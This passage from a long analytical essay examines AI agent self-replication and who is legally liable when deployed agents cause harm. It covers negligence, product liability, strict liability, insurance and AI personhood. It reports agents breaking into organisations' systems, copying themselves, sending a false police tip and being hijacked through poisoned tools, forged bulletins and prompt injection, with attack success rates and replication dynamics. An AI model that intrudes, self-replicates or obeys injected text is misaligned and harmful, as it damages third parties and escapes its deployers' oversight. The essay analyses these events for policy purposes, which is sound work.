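Sceptics can point to identity checks, the cost of hardware, and security teams that look for unusual activity. The checks and the cost mainly affect an agent that pays for its hardware, and RepliBench shows that models can get through simplified versions of the checks. An agent that takes over other people's machines avoids both, but it has to carry out many break-ins, any of which somebody might notice.

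Detection is therefore the most important of the three, but results this year have been mixed. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue. Two of the three organisations that Claude models entered had noticed nothing. These organisations had technical staff, whereas the owner of a compromised TV box would probably notice only that it had become slow.

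Slow replication helps defenders. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one would become about a thousand in a month. To hold the number steady, defenders would have to remove half of all copies in each doubling period. A company could do that on its own network, but it would be much harder across household devices in many countries, with no central point to shut off. Zhou and Freeman recommend making systems harder to enter, but they also say to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

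On this evidence, the first lasting case of self-replication is more likely to involve an open-weight model of average ability than one of the most capable closed models. Somebody will probably have told it to spread, as most of the researchers did in their tests, and it will run on badly secured machines. The tests give little reason to expect a leading closed model to copy its own weights to outside machines.

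### Instructions that spread between agents

Instructions can spread from one agent to another with almost none of this effort, because the agents' deployers already supply the model, the machine and the money.

Attackers can reach agents through shared tools and add-ons, as the hundreds of malicious uploads to ClawHub and Hugging Face showed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that when ten models worked with malicious code repositories, the attacks succeeded in 82 to 95% of cases. Adding a written safety reminder cut the rate to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and to 21% for GPT-5.2, but the rate stayed near 90% for Kimi K2 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

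The researchers conclude that reminders offer only "superficial protection". That seems too harsh for the first three models. But anyone can publish a poisoned tool that is available to all agents at once, and it will work on those whose models ignore the reminder.

Agents can also prolong the problem by saving what they read. In a 48-hour experiment, the same researchers ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and found that the agents stored what they had learned in six forms, including notes, logs, program code and the file that holds their basic instructions. An owner who inspects only one of these will miss what is stored in the others. The more capable models tended to rewrite their basic instructions in response to what they read, while weaker ones read the posts and changed nothing. Agents that started with strict security instructions mostly didn't change their instruction file.

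Surprisingly, the rewriting seems to have made agents safer. The researchers gave the file that one agent had rewritten to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. The attacks' success rate fell for all four, with the largest drop for Qwen3-32B, from 53% to 33%. This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested only one file, and for two of the models the improvement was one attack out of 30.

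The researchers attribute the improvement to the subject matter on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. The agents happened to pick up good advice. If the popular posts had recommended something harmful, agents that save what they read could have stored that just as easily, and their owners would have had no more control over it.

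## Who is liable when a deployed agent does harm?

An agent can do harm simply by doing its deployer's work badly, without escaping or being hijacked. Suppose a letting company uses an agent to look after a block of flats, and the agent can read tenants' messages, control the heating and order supplies. It orders 40 boilers instead of four. Later, to save money, it turns off the heating in an empty flat during a frost. The pipes burst, and the water ruins the furniture of the man downstairs, who owns his flat and has never dealt with the company.

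The supplier wants payment for 40 boilers, and the neighbour wants new furniture. The letting company wants someone else to pay for both. These claims depend on different areas of law, which apply to different people.

### Can an agent bind its deployer to a contract?

The law of agency governs people who act for someone else, called the principal, as when an employee signs orders for a firm. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the standard American definition, which requires both the principal and the agent to consent. The principal agrees that the agent may act on its behalf and under its control, with the power to change its legal position. Software cannot agree to anything or owe anyone a duty, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense.

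The letting company has probably still bought 40 boilers. A court can treat the software as the company's means of placing the order, much like an online order form. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. The company might get out of the deal if the supplier could tell that the number was a mistake, but 40 is a plausible order for a firm that manages many flats.

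Liability is harder to assign when the agent's goal is vague. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make a million on a retail website. The instruction leaves unclear which websites the agent may use, what it must report, and whether it may pass work to other agents. With a human representative, courts look at what the principal authorised and what an outsider could reasonably believe was authorised. An AI agent's authority depends on a prompt, a set of permissions and the deployer's unspoken assumptions, but a supplier sees only that the agent was able to place the order.

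Scholars disagree about how much of agency law should apply to AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, describes one proposal that would amend the law to recognise programs as agents and identify the principal as whoever supervises the program and can directly control it. The review notes that most of this work assumes the common law, the judge-made tradition of England and the United States, and ignores other legal systems. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* proposes treating agency law as a list of harms to avoid rather than applying it directly.

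A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt warns, with good reason, that if courts applied this rule mechanically to software, a deployer could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

### Did somebody fail to take reasonable care?

The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved, so he would normally sue for negligence. He has to show that the letting company owed him a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused damage it could have foreseen. In California, according to an analysis by the state legislature, people are liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

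This claim concerns the company's conduct, not the agent's reasoning. The neighbour would argue that the company should have set a minimum temperature that the agent could not change, so that it could not turn off the heating in freezing weather. Kolt points to an American rule that makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, a deployer would not avoid liability by ignoring what its agent did, because failing to supervise it would itself be the fault.

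Companies often call this kind of failure a "misconfiguration", as Anthropic did after its models entered three organisations' systems, but the word may not help them in court. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm KnowBe4, argues that excessive permissions or missing records can be evidence of a breach of duty. KnowBe4 has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, but the point is sound, because a misconfiguration is something a person set up wrongly and could have checked.

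In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and he relied on that advice. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case is a weak precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal and the chatbot only supplied information, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that the deployer has permitted to act.

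California has put the same principle into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes it more accurately as "narrow but targeted".

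AB 316 bars defendants from pleading that the agent acted by itself, but it does not make anyone liable. The injured person still has to prove the case, and the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another party. The foreseeability argument could bring back much of what the statute excludes, because a defendant can still say that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents at all, because their behaviour is so hard to predict.

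Courts could limit this argument by asking only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. The letting company could know that an unheated flat may flood in a frost without predicting the agent's exact decision. The argument also gets weaker with every published incident. OpenAI would struggle to claim surprise about anything its agents did after 27 June, when its on-call staff already knew that the agents were using a server as a message board.

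Judges will soon face such arguments. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic warns liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

### When is an agent a defective product?

Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for the damage a defect causes even if it was careful, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Lawyers disputed whether the EU's previous rules, from 1985, covered software. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI, according to the law firm Covington (2025). EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so it does not cover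 this summer's incidents.

The directive mainly makes manufacturers liable. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent or sells it under its own brand. If the letting company rents its agent from a property-software firm, the neighbour could claim against that firm. He might also have a claim against the developer of the underlying model, as the maker of a defective component. The letting company only uses the product, so the directive does not normally make it liable.

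The directive makes a large exception for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Someone who suffers damage from an agent program that its owner downloaded for free may therefore have no manufacturer to sue, although a company that builds the same program into a paid product becomes liable for it.

The type of loss also matters, because the directive covers only injury, psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction of private data. It would cover the neighbour's furniture, but not the surplus boilers or the money lost when an agent empties a customer's account, because it excludes pure money losses. This gap is serious for agents in particular, because they mostly spend money, send messages and change business records.

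Proving a defect is also difficult when the product is a model with billions of parameters. According to Reed Smith, courts can help by ordering a manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and by presuming a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It is still unclear what counts as a defect in an agent that handles the heating properly 999 times out of 1,000. The manufacturer could also argue that the agent was sound and the letting company gave it the wrong permissions.

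In most countries, manufacturers have a further defence if science at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland excludes this defence, while Germany keeps it. Makers of agents would struggle to use it for behaviour that AI companies have already described in their publications.

Many countries will miss the deadline. By Reed Smith's count in late summer, three of the 27 member states had finished, twelve had drafts, seven had taken only first steps and five had made no visible progress. Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). These delays matter because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the national law exists, a court can at most interpret the old rules in light of the directive.

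American law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The ruling did not find the company liable, and like *Moffatt*, the case concerned a chatbot rather than an agent that acts.

### What Europe left out

The neighbour can still sue the letting company itself, because the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves national claims based on contract or fault in place. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, for instance by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output, but withdrew it in 2025. Deployers therefore still face fault rules that vary from country to country, while manufacturers will face fairly uniform rules across the EU.

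The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. She compared AI to a phone charger, saying nobody hesitates to blame the manufacturer when one explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

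The AI Act, by contrast, sets duties and penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But the Act gives the neighbour no right to compensation for his furniture.

The Act's main duties for deployers apply only to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Deployers in these cases must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments postponed them to December 2027. Once they apply, a breach could help an injured person prove negligence. They would be of little help to the neighbour, because ordering boilers and adjusting the heating in a flat are unlikely to count as high-risk uses.

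### Crimes without a guilty mind

Computer-misuse laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access, including access gained with software. The basic offences require a person who meant to gain access, so prosecutors would have had a straightforward case if an OpenAI employee had personally broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff meant to run a test, and the agents that pursued the break-in have no state of mind that criminal law recognises.

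A smaller incident shows how an agent's actions can leave nobody clearly liable. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A person who knowingly sent a false tip could face charges. But Anthropic seems to have found out only months later, when it went through its logs, so it is hard to see who could have had the necessary knowledge. Civil law offers little either, because the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, which left hardly any damage to compensate.

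Some crimes require only recklessness or gross negligence. *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (Baker, 2026) argues that state prosecutors should charge AI companies and their managers with criminal negligence. Baker, an economist, imagines an AI system that breaks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, and another that scrambles a bank's records beyond repair. The argument is much stronger for the crashes, because criminal law commonly punishes gross carelessness that kills but rarely punishes careless damage to data. Prosecutors would also have to show that particular managers knew of the danger or ignored an obvious one, but the warnings inside OpenAI did not reach the people in charge.

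Criminal law therefore fits best when a person uses an agent to commit a crime. When an agent goes wrong in ordinary use, criminal law is likely to matter only if the harm is grave and somebody had clear warnings.

### How far can contracts shift the loss?

Businesses usually agree in advance who pays if something goes wrong. The property-software firm might cap its liability to the letting company at a year's fees, or the letting company might insist on an indemnity, a promise that the software firm will reimburse it for claims that others bring against it. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but small firms and private users mostly accept the provider's terms.

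Companies that agents deal with can protect themselves in the same way. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase warned its customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent, according to ActuIA. Moltbook's terms also make users responsible for their agents. Since the Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses, a customer whose agent makes a bad payment could have no claim against the bank or the agent's manufacturer.

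None of this affects the neighbour's claim, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Even if the letting company's contract makes the software firm responsible for everything, he can still sue the letting company, which must then try to recover the money from the software firm. If the software firm has gone bankrupt, the letting company bears the loss. Under the directive, the manufacturer cannot use a contract term against an injured person either.

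American regulators have taken a similar view of companies that blame their suppliers. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites the Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. It concludes that a large organisation cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a vendor's design. The case ended in a settlement and did not involve agents, so it indicates how regulators think rather than how a court would rule.

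### Should the deployer or the maker bear the main burden?

The argument for holding the deployer liable is that it chose the agent's task and permissions. Only the letting company knew that its agent controlled the heating in a building with old pipes. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten specialists in AI governance and a survey of 370 executives, reports that regulators tend to hold the deployer responsible rather than the model's vendor. The deployer is also the party that an injured stranger can most easily find.

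In the same interviews, the specialists said deployers struggle to keep a human in charge of each agent. Some companies have thousands of agents, many built by employees with no technical training. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Deployers also cause part of it themselves, because agents often run with all the access rights of the employee who created them. An employer can change that without help from the model's developer.

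Those who would hold developers or makers of agent software liable reply that a deployer cannot inspect or retrain a model. As a practical test, Kolt proposes that courts or legislators ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, rather than who is most to blame. The answer depends on what each party knows and can change, and it will not be the same for all agents.

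| Party | What it can change in advance | What it often cannot know | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model's general behaviour | Each deployer's instructions and permissions | The largest can |
| Agent-software maker | Approval steps, spending limits, logs | How each customer will set up the agent | Ranges from large companies to unpaid volunteers |
| Deployer | The task, the permissions, the supervision | How the developer trained the model and what its tests found | Ranges from banks to private individuals |

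In the Hugging Face incident this dispute hardly arises, because OpenAI both developed the models and deployed the agents. It matters in cases like the letting company's, where the software maker could have prevented the flood by building in a frost limit and the deployer could have prevented it by setting one. The maker is also not always the party with money. Character.AI, for example, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October, as Kahn's newsletter noted.

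OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. The proposal covers security duties, not compensation, and leaves open who pays when several parties controlled part of the same agent. Tews and Kolpakov (2026) propose in *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* that legislators settle that question for agents that act with a person's login details. They would also make marketplaces for agent add-ons liable if they fail to act against malicious add-ons.

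Strict liability would go further by making someone pay for harm however careful they were, as many legal systems do with the owner of a tiger. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants American courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which can injure people even when everyone takes reasonable care. The hosting provider and the user would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either and leave the two to divide the cost. Juries would no longer have to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI research.

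Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, admits that courts developed this doctrine for physical harm, not for stolen data or lost money. American courts also generally reserve it for uncommon activities, and more than a billion people now use AI. The doctrine therefore fits a company that tests hacking agents with their safeguards removed much better than a letting company that orders boilers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similarly narrow liability framework, which according to Stanciuc would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

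Kahn warns that broader strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The last is plausible because a developer that must pay for every customer's mistakes may prefer to run the service itself. Kolt sees a related danger in holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones, because large developers might leave specialised agents to smaller firms that make less safe products.

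A more modest proposal is to assign responsibility before deployment. Legal and technical experts at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) favoured making a named party responsible for each stage, from setting up the model to deployment. Each party could then add safeguards and price its risk. Tang and Saadé take up the idea, but only as a starting point for legal experts, and they do not say which party should be liable.

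They predict that deployers who bear the full risk will adopt agents cautiously, that platforms that bear it will restrict what agents can do, and that companies may postpone deployment if nobody knows who bears it. A survey they cite casts doubt on the last prediction. In it, 96% of technology professionals called agents a growing security risk, yet 98% of organisations planned to use more of them. Unclear liability does not seem to have held these organisations back, perhaps because they expect others to bear much of the loss.

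Assigning responsibility in advance protects strangers only if legislation does it, because a contract cannot take away the neighbour's claim or guarantee that anyone can pay it. In ordinary cases, making the deployer and the commercial maker jointly liable seems better than choosing one of them, provided that each contributed to the harm through carelessness or a defect. The neighbour could claim from whichever firm he can find that has the money, and the two firms, which know far more than he does about how the agent worked, could argue over their shares.

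## Who answers for copies and for hijacked agents?

The letting company's neighbour knew whom to sue, because a traceable company ran the only agent involved and nobody had tampered with it. Liability is harder to assign when a stranger's text has redirected an agent, or when copies that nobody meant to start cause the damage.

Another invented case involves both hijacking and copying. A four-person firm services commercial freezers. Its agent reads manufacturers' technical bulletins and adjusts customers' equipment over the internet. Someone plants a forged bulletin with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. It installs a copy of its program on the control computer for each of the nine rooms in a cold store. On Friday evening the firm notices odd behaviour, switches off its agent and goes home. The copies keep running because they reach their model through an account that the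 attacker supplied. They turn off the freezers, and by Monday fish worth $900,000 has spoiled.

### Does the attacker's crime excuse the firm?

A defendant in a negligence case can argue that someone else's later act broke the chain of causation, meaning that this act was the true cause of the damage. A stranger's deliberate crime often breaks the chain, but not if the defendant should have guarded against that crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who left a client's house unlocked had to pay for the jewellery that a thief took.

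The firm is in the decorator's position if it should have expected someone to try to hijack its agent, and it probably should have. RSIS's *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025) describes how researchers took over an AI assistant by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. Lights flickered, shutters opened, and the assistant accessed files without the user's consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, given published incidents, deployers ought to know that this sort of harm can happen. The firm had to foresee only harm of that general kind, not the forged freezer bulletin itself, and it knew that its agent read outsiders' documents and could turn off freezers.

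The model's developer has a better defence. American courts hesitate to hold sellers responsible for what other people do with ordinary goods. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites rulings that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of customers can't easily know which of them will connect it to freezers.

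*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that showing the hijacking was foreseeable doesn't settle how to divide the blame, and proposes that courts use an agent's log to find where it departed from the task its user authorised. In the freezer case, the log would show that the agent worked normally until it opened the bulletin. That would help prove that the firm didn't order the damage, but a court would still have to determine who should have kept text in a bulletin from controlling a freezer.

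A successful attack doesn't prove carelessness either. In the public competition on prompt injection, some attempts succeeded against every model, so even careful deployers will sometimes have their agents hijacked. Some duties apply regardless of fault. If a hijacked agent emails a customer's medical history to a stranger, the deployer has to report the leak under European data-protection law, as the newsletter secureagentics points out in *update 46 who is actually accountable*. But whether the firm must pay for the fish depends on the precautions it took.

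### How much care is enough?

American courts sometimes use a formula to decide whether a defendant was negligent. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce the probability, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents.

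Suppose the firm faces a 2% chance per year of a hijacking like this one. Its expected loss is 2% of $900,000, or $18,000 a year. If an employee had to approve every command that turns off a freezer, the chance would fall to 0.5% and the expected loss to $4,500. Requiring approval would cost $6,000 a year in staff time and prevent $13,500 of expected loss, so the firm was negligent not to do so.

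Copying makes L larger. A single copy could have ruined only one room of fish, worth $100,000. If the agent software had enforced a limit of one room, the expected loss would have been $16,000 a year lower, even if hijackings were just as likely.

P is the hardest term to estimate. The competition measured success per attempt, and nobody knows how many attempts a freezer firm will face in a year. A judge who knows that the fish spoiled may also overestimate how likely that was beforehand. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that negligence is harder to prove while norms about reasonable AI safety are still emerging. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and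 other alleged incidents, may provide some guidance. According to Blycha and colleagues, it will test whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

Hand's formula also includes losses that the firm would never have to bear. The firm has only $100,000, so the approval step saves it at most 1.5% of that, or $1,500 a year. A firm that cared only about its own money would not spend $6,000 on the approval step.

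### Does the firm answer for the copies?

The firm can say that it didn't order the copies, couldn't see them and thought it had shut everything down.

Not having ordered the copies is a weak excuse. Employers pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if nobody ordered it. They don't pay when the employee was pursuing business of their own, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao compares this to an agent that drifts from its task without checking with the user. But the victim of a frolic can sue the employee, whereas a copy has no money and can't be sued. Treating the copy's actions as a frolic would therefore take away a defendant without giving the cold store another, unless it could bring a product claim against a manufacturer, a possibility Yao also raises.

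California's AB 316 would stop the firm from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the firm might reply that it never used the copies. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, since the firm started the original agent and gave it the permissions it needed to copy itself.

The firm's better excuse is that it couldn't see the copies. Nobody can supervise something they don't know about, but that excuses only what the firm did after the copies appeared. Its earlier mistake was to let an agent that reads strangers' documents install software on customers' machines. Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible director could approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

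The firm's belief that everything was off helps it only if it checked. Even OpenAI found one more version running six days after it had shut down all the work it knew of. A four-person firm can't carry out a forensic search on a Friday evening, but it could have changed its passwords and telephoned the cold store, a call that would have cost almost nothing compared with $900,000 worth of fish.

It is harder to say how long the firm should remain responsible, because copies can keep making copies for months. Under the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, someone who loses an animal remains its legal keeper until another person becomes its keeper. A similar rule for agents would be useful because every copy whose first deployer was known would have somebody responsible for it.

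The rule would need to change so that a takeover releases the first deployer only if the new keeper can be identified. In the freezer case, the attacker pays for the copies' model and has arguably become their new keeper, so without this change the firm would be released and liability would fall on someone nobody can find. Even with the change, one mistake could leave four people answerable for thousands of copies that they can't reach and that strangers may have altered. It would be fairer to hold them liable only for harm caused by their own carelessness in launching the agent or cleaning up after it.

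Sometimes nobody can find even the first deployer. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change. *How to Count AIs* points out that everyone who runs agents has a reason to make them hard to trace, because a clear link to an agent can expose its owner to claims. Even a deployer whom investigators identify may be abroad, dead or out of money.

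Reid and colleagues accept that some risks from interacting agents are not the responsibility of any existing actor. To be compensated when such a risk causes harm, the injured party needs either a defendant elsewhere in the chain who can pay or money that somebody set aside beforehand.

### Who pays the $900,000?

Suppose a court finds the freezer firm 50% at fault, the attacker 30%, and the agent-software maker, which shipped its program without an approval step, 20%. Nobody can trace the attacker, so how much the cold store recovers depends on the liability rule.

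| Rule | Firm's side pays | Software maker pays | Cold store recovers | Cold store loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $100,000 of the $450,000 it owes | $180,000 | $280,000 | $620,000 |
| The maker is liable for the whole loss | $100,000 | $800,000 | $900,000 | nothing |
| Only the firm is liable, but it carries $500,000 of compulsory insurance | $100,000, plus $500,000 from its insurer | nothing | $600,000 | $300,000 |

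If the maker is liable for the whole loss, the cold store is compensated in full, but the maker pays 89% of it after being only 20% at fault. Many American states have restricted this kind of joint liability because it seems unfair. Making the maker pay only its 20% share is also unfair, because the cold store did nothing wrong and would lose $620,000. Joint liability also works only if the maker has money. If unpaid volunteers wrote the software, the cold store might recover no more than the firm's $100,000.

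When each party pays only its own share, the amount recovered also depends on whether the court may assign a share to someone absent from the case, which some American states allow and others don't. If the court had to divide all the fault between the firm and the maker, keeping their shares in the same proportion, the maker's share would rise from 20% to two sevenths, and the cold store would recover about $357,000.

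### Would strict liability help?

Under strict liability, the cold store would not have to prove carelessness, but this would not help find the attacker or give the firm more money. If the firm alone were strictly liable and had no insurance, the cold store would get $100,000.

SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) compares agents to dogs. It holds the owner at fault when a dog bites someone, even if "it's never done that before". This is stricter than the traditional common-law rule, under which a dog's owner, unlike a tiger's, is strictly liable only if they knew the animal was dangerous. More usefully, the article compares the limits on an agent to a fence. A fence that held a golden retriever for years won't hold a Belgian Malinois, and a deployer who moves to a more capable model may likewise need stronger limits.

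Ramakrishnan raises the serious objection that, under strict liability, developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would have to pay for the theft. To avoid such claims, it would train the model to refuse many useful requests. Some scholars reply that governments could subsidise developers for the benefits they provide. But even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by blocking any answer that might lead to a claim.

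Another option is to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that attacks power stations by itself would presumably count as abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code would, or one that finds them only in simple code.

This objection is persuasive for developers of general-purpose models. It is weaker for a deployer who lets an agent copy itself onto other people's machines, because the deployer gets most of the benefit and can easily forbid the copying. Strict liability could reasonably apply to such a deployer, provided the deployer has insurance.

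Ramakrishnan proposes a milder change that would make it easier for victims to prove their case. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, a jury could conclude from that alone that the developer was careless. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions by searching its own records, which a company that feared lawsuits might not do.

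### Insurance, bonds and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would require a deployer to have cover before running an agent, as drivers must before taking a car on the road. It would help prevent harm as well as compensate for it. An insurer that covers the freezer firm for $500,000 expects to pay $10,000 a year if the chance of a hijacking is 2%, and $2,500 if the approval step reduces it to 0.5%. If premiums follow these figures, the firm saves $7,500 a year by spending $6,000 on the approval step, which wasn't worthwhile for the firm without insurance.

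However, insurers may not be able to price the risk. Ramakrishnan expects developers' risk to be hard to price because people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways. A deployer whose agent only manages freezers is easier to insure, but the same attack may hit many deployers at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each pay a $10,000 premium, which raises $100 million. In an ordinary year, 2% of them claim $500,000 each, which the premiums just cover. If one poisoned add-on reaches a fifth of the firms, the claims come to $1 billion. Insurers can cap their total payments, but then victims of the largest attacks would recover the smallest share of their losses.

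A bond is money that the deployer deposits, or a guarantor promises, before the agent starts. American coal companies post bonds so that there is money to restore the land even if the company goes bankrupt. Bonds suit agents that may outlast their owners, but they are expensive. If the freezer firm borrows at 8%, a $900,000 deposit costs it $72,000 a year, four times the expected loss. A $50,000 deposit is affordable but would cover only half of one room's fish. The rules would also have to specify whether each copy needs its own bond. Bonds therefore seem best suited to a few dangerous projects at large companies, such as tests of agents that hack or replicate.

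A compensation fund pays victims when nobody else can. In Britain, motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents, financed by a levy on developers and cloud providers, could cover the attacker's $270,000 share of the cold store's loss.

But it is not obvious why such a fund should cover only harm by AI, as Ramakrishnan points out. If a human hacker turned off a cold store's freezers, the store would get nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that it would be wasteful to make victims prove a case against a developer in court before a government scheme pays them. The example of untraced drivers partly answers the first objection, since a group that benefits from a risky activity can fairly pay for the harm nobody can trace. A flat levy would still charge careful and careless companies the same, so the fund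 should be a last resort.

For agents that can change other people's systems, the best combination is probably compulsory insurance for deployers, joint liability for careless commercial makers, and a fund for any remaining losses. Insurance would also make joint liability less harsh on makers. If the freezer firm had $500,000 of insurance, the software maker would pay between $300,000 and $450,000 instead of $800,000, depending on whether the firm had to help pay the attacker's share.

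### Could a victim sue the agent itself?

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, so an agent wouldn't have to be conscious to become one. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Its AI manager would hold a secret digital key and issue limited permissions to other agents. Anything an agent did with those permissions would count as the company's act, so the company could not argue that a copy had exceeded its instructions.

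They argue that holding humans liable is not enough, because often no human could reasonably have prevented what an agent did. They compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee but could not punish the employee. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so if a company can lose both in a lawsuit, the AIs that run it have a reason to obey the law, whether or not they have feelings about it. This is a prediction about how capable agents would respond to incentives, and nobody has tested it on real A-corps.

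An A-corp would not have helped the cold store much. The freezer copies used the attacker's account and needed no company key to turn off the freezers, so their acts would not have counted as the company's. Even if they had, an A-corp with $100,000 could have paid only that much, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which its owners would not have to cover the rest. They reply that courts can already make owners pay if a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that people who negligently create a harmful AI remain liable. But a victim who relies on these rules is again suing a human. Arbel and colleagues would also accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

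Legal personhood need not protect an agent from shutdown. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that governments create companies and can dissolve them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that non-human corporations could come to rule a country that grants AIs personhood. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that corporations already act as non-human intelligences that pursue profit even when it harms people. This is partly true, but courts can send the managers of today's corporations to prison.

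### Companies that copy themselves

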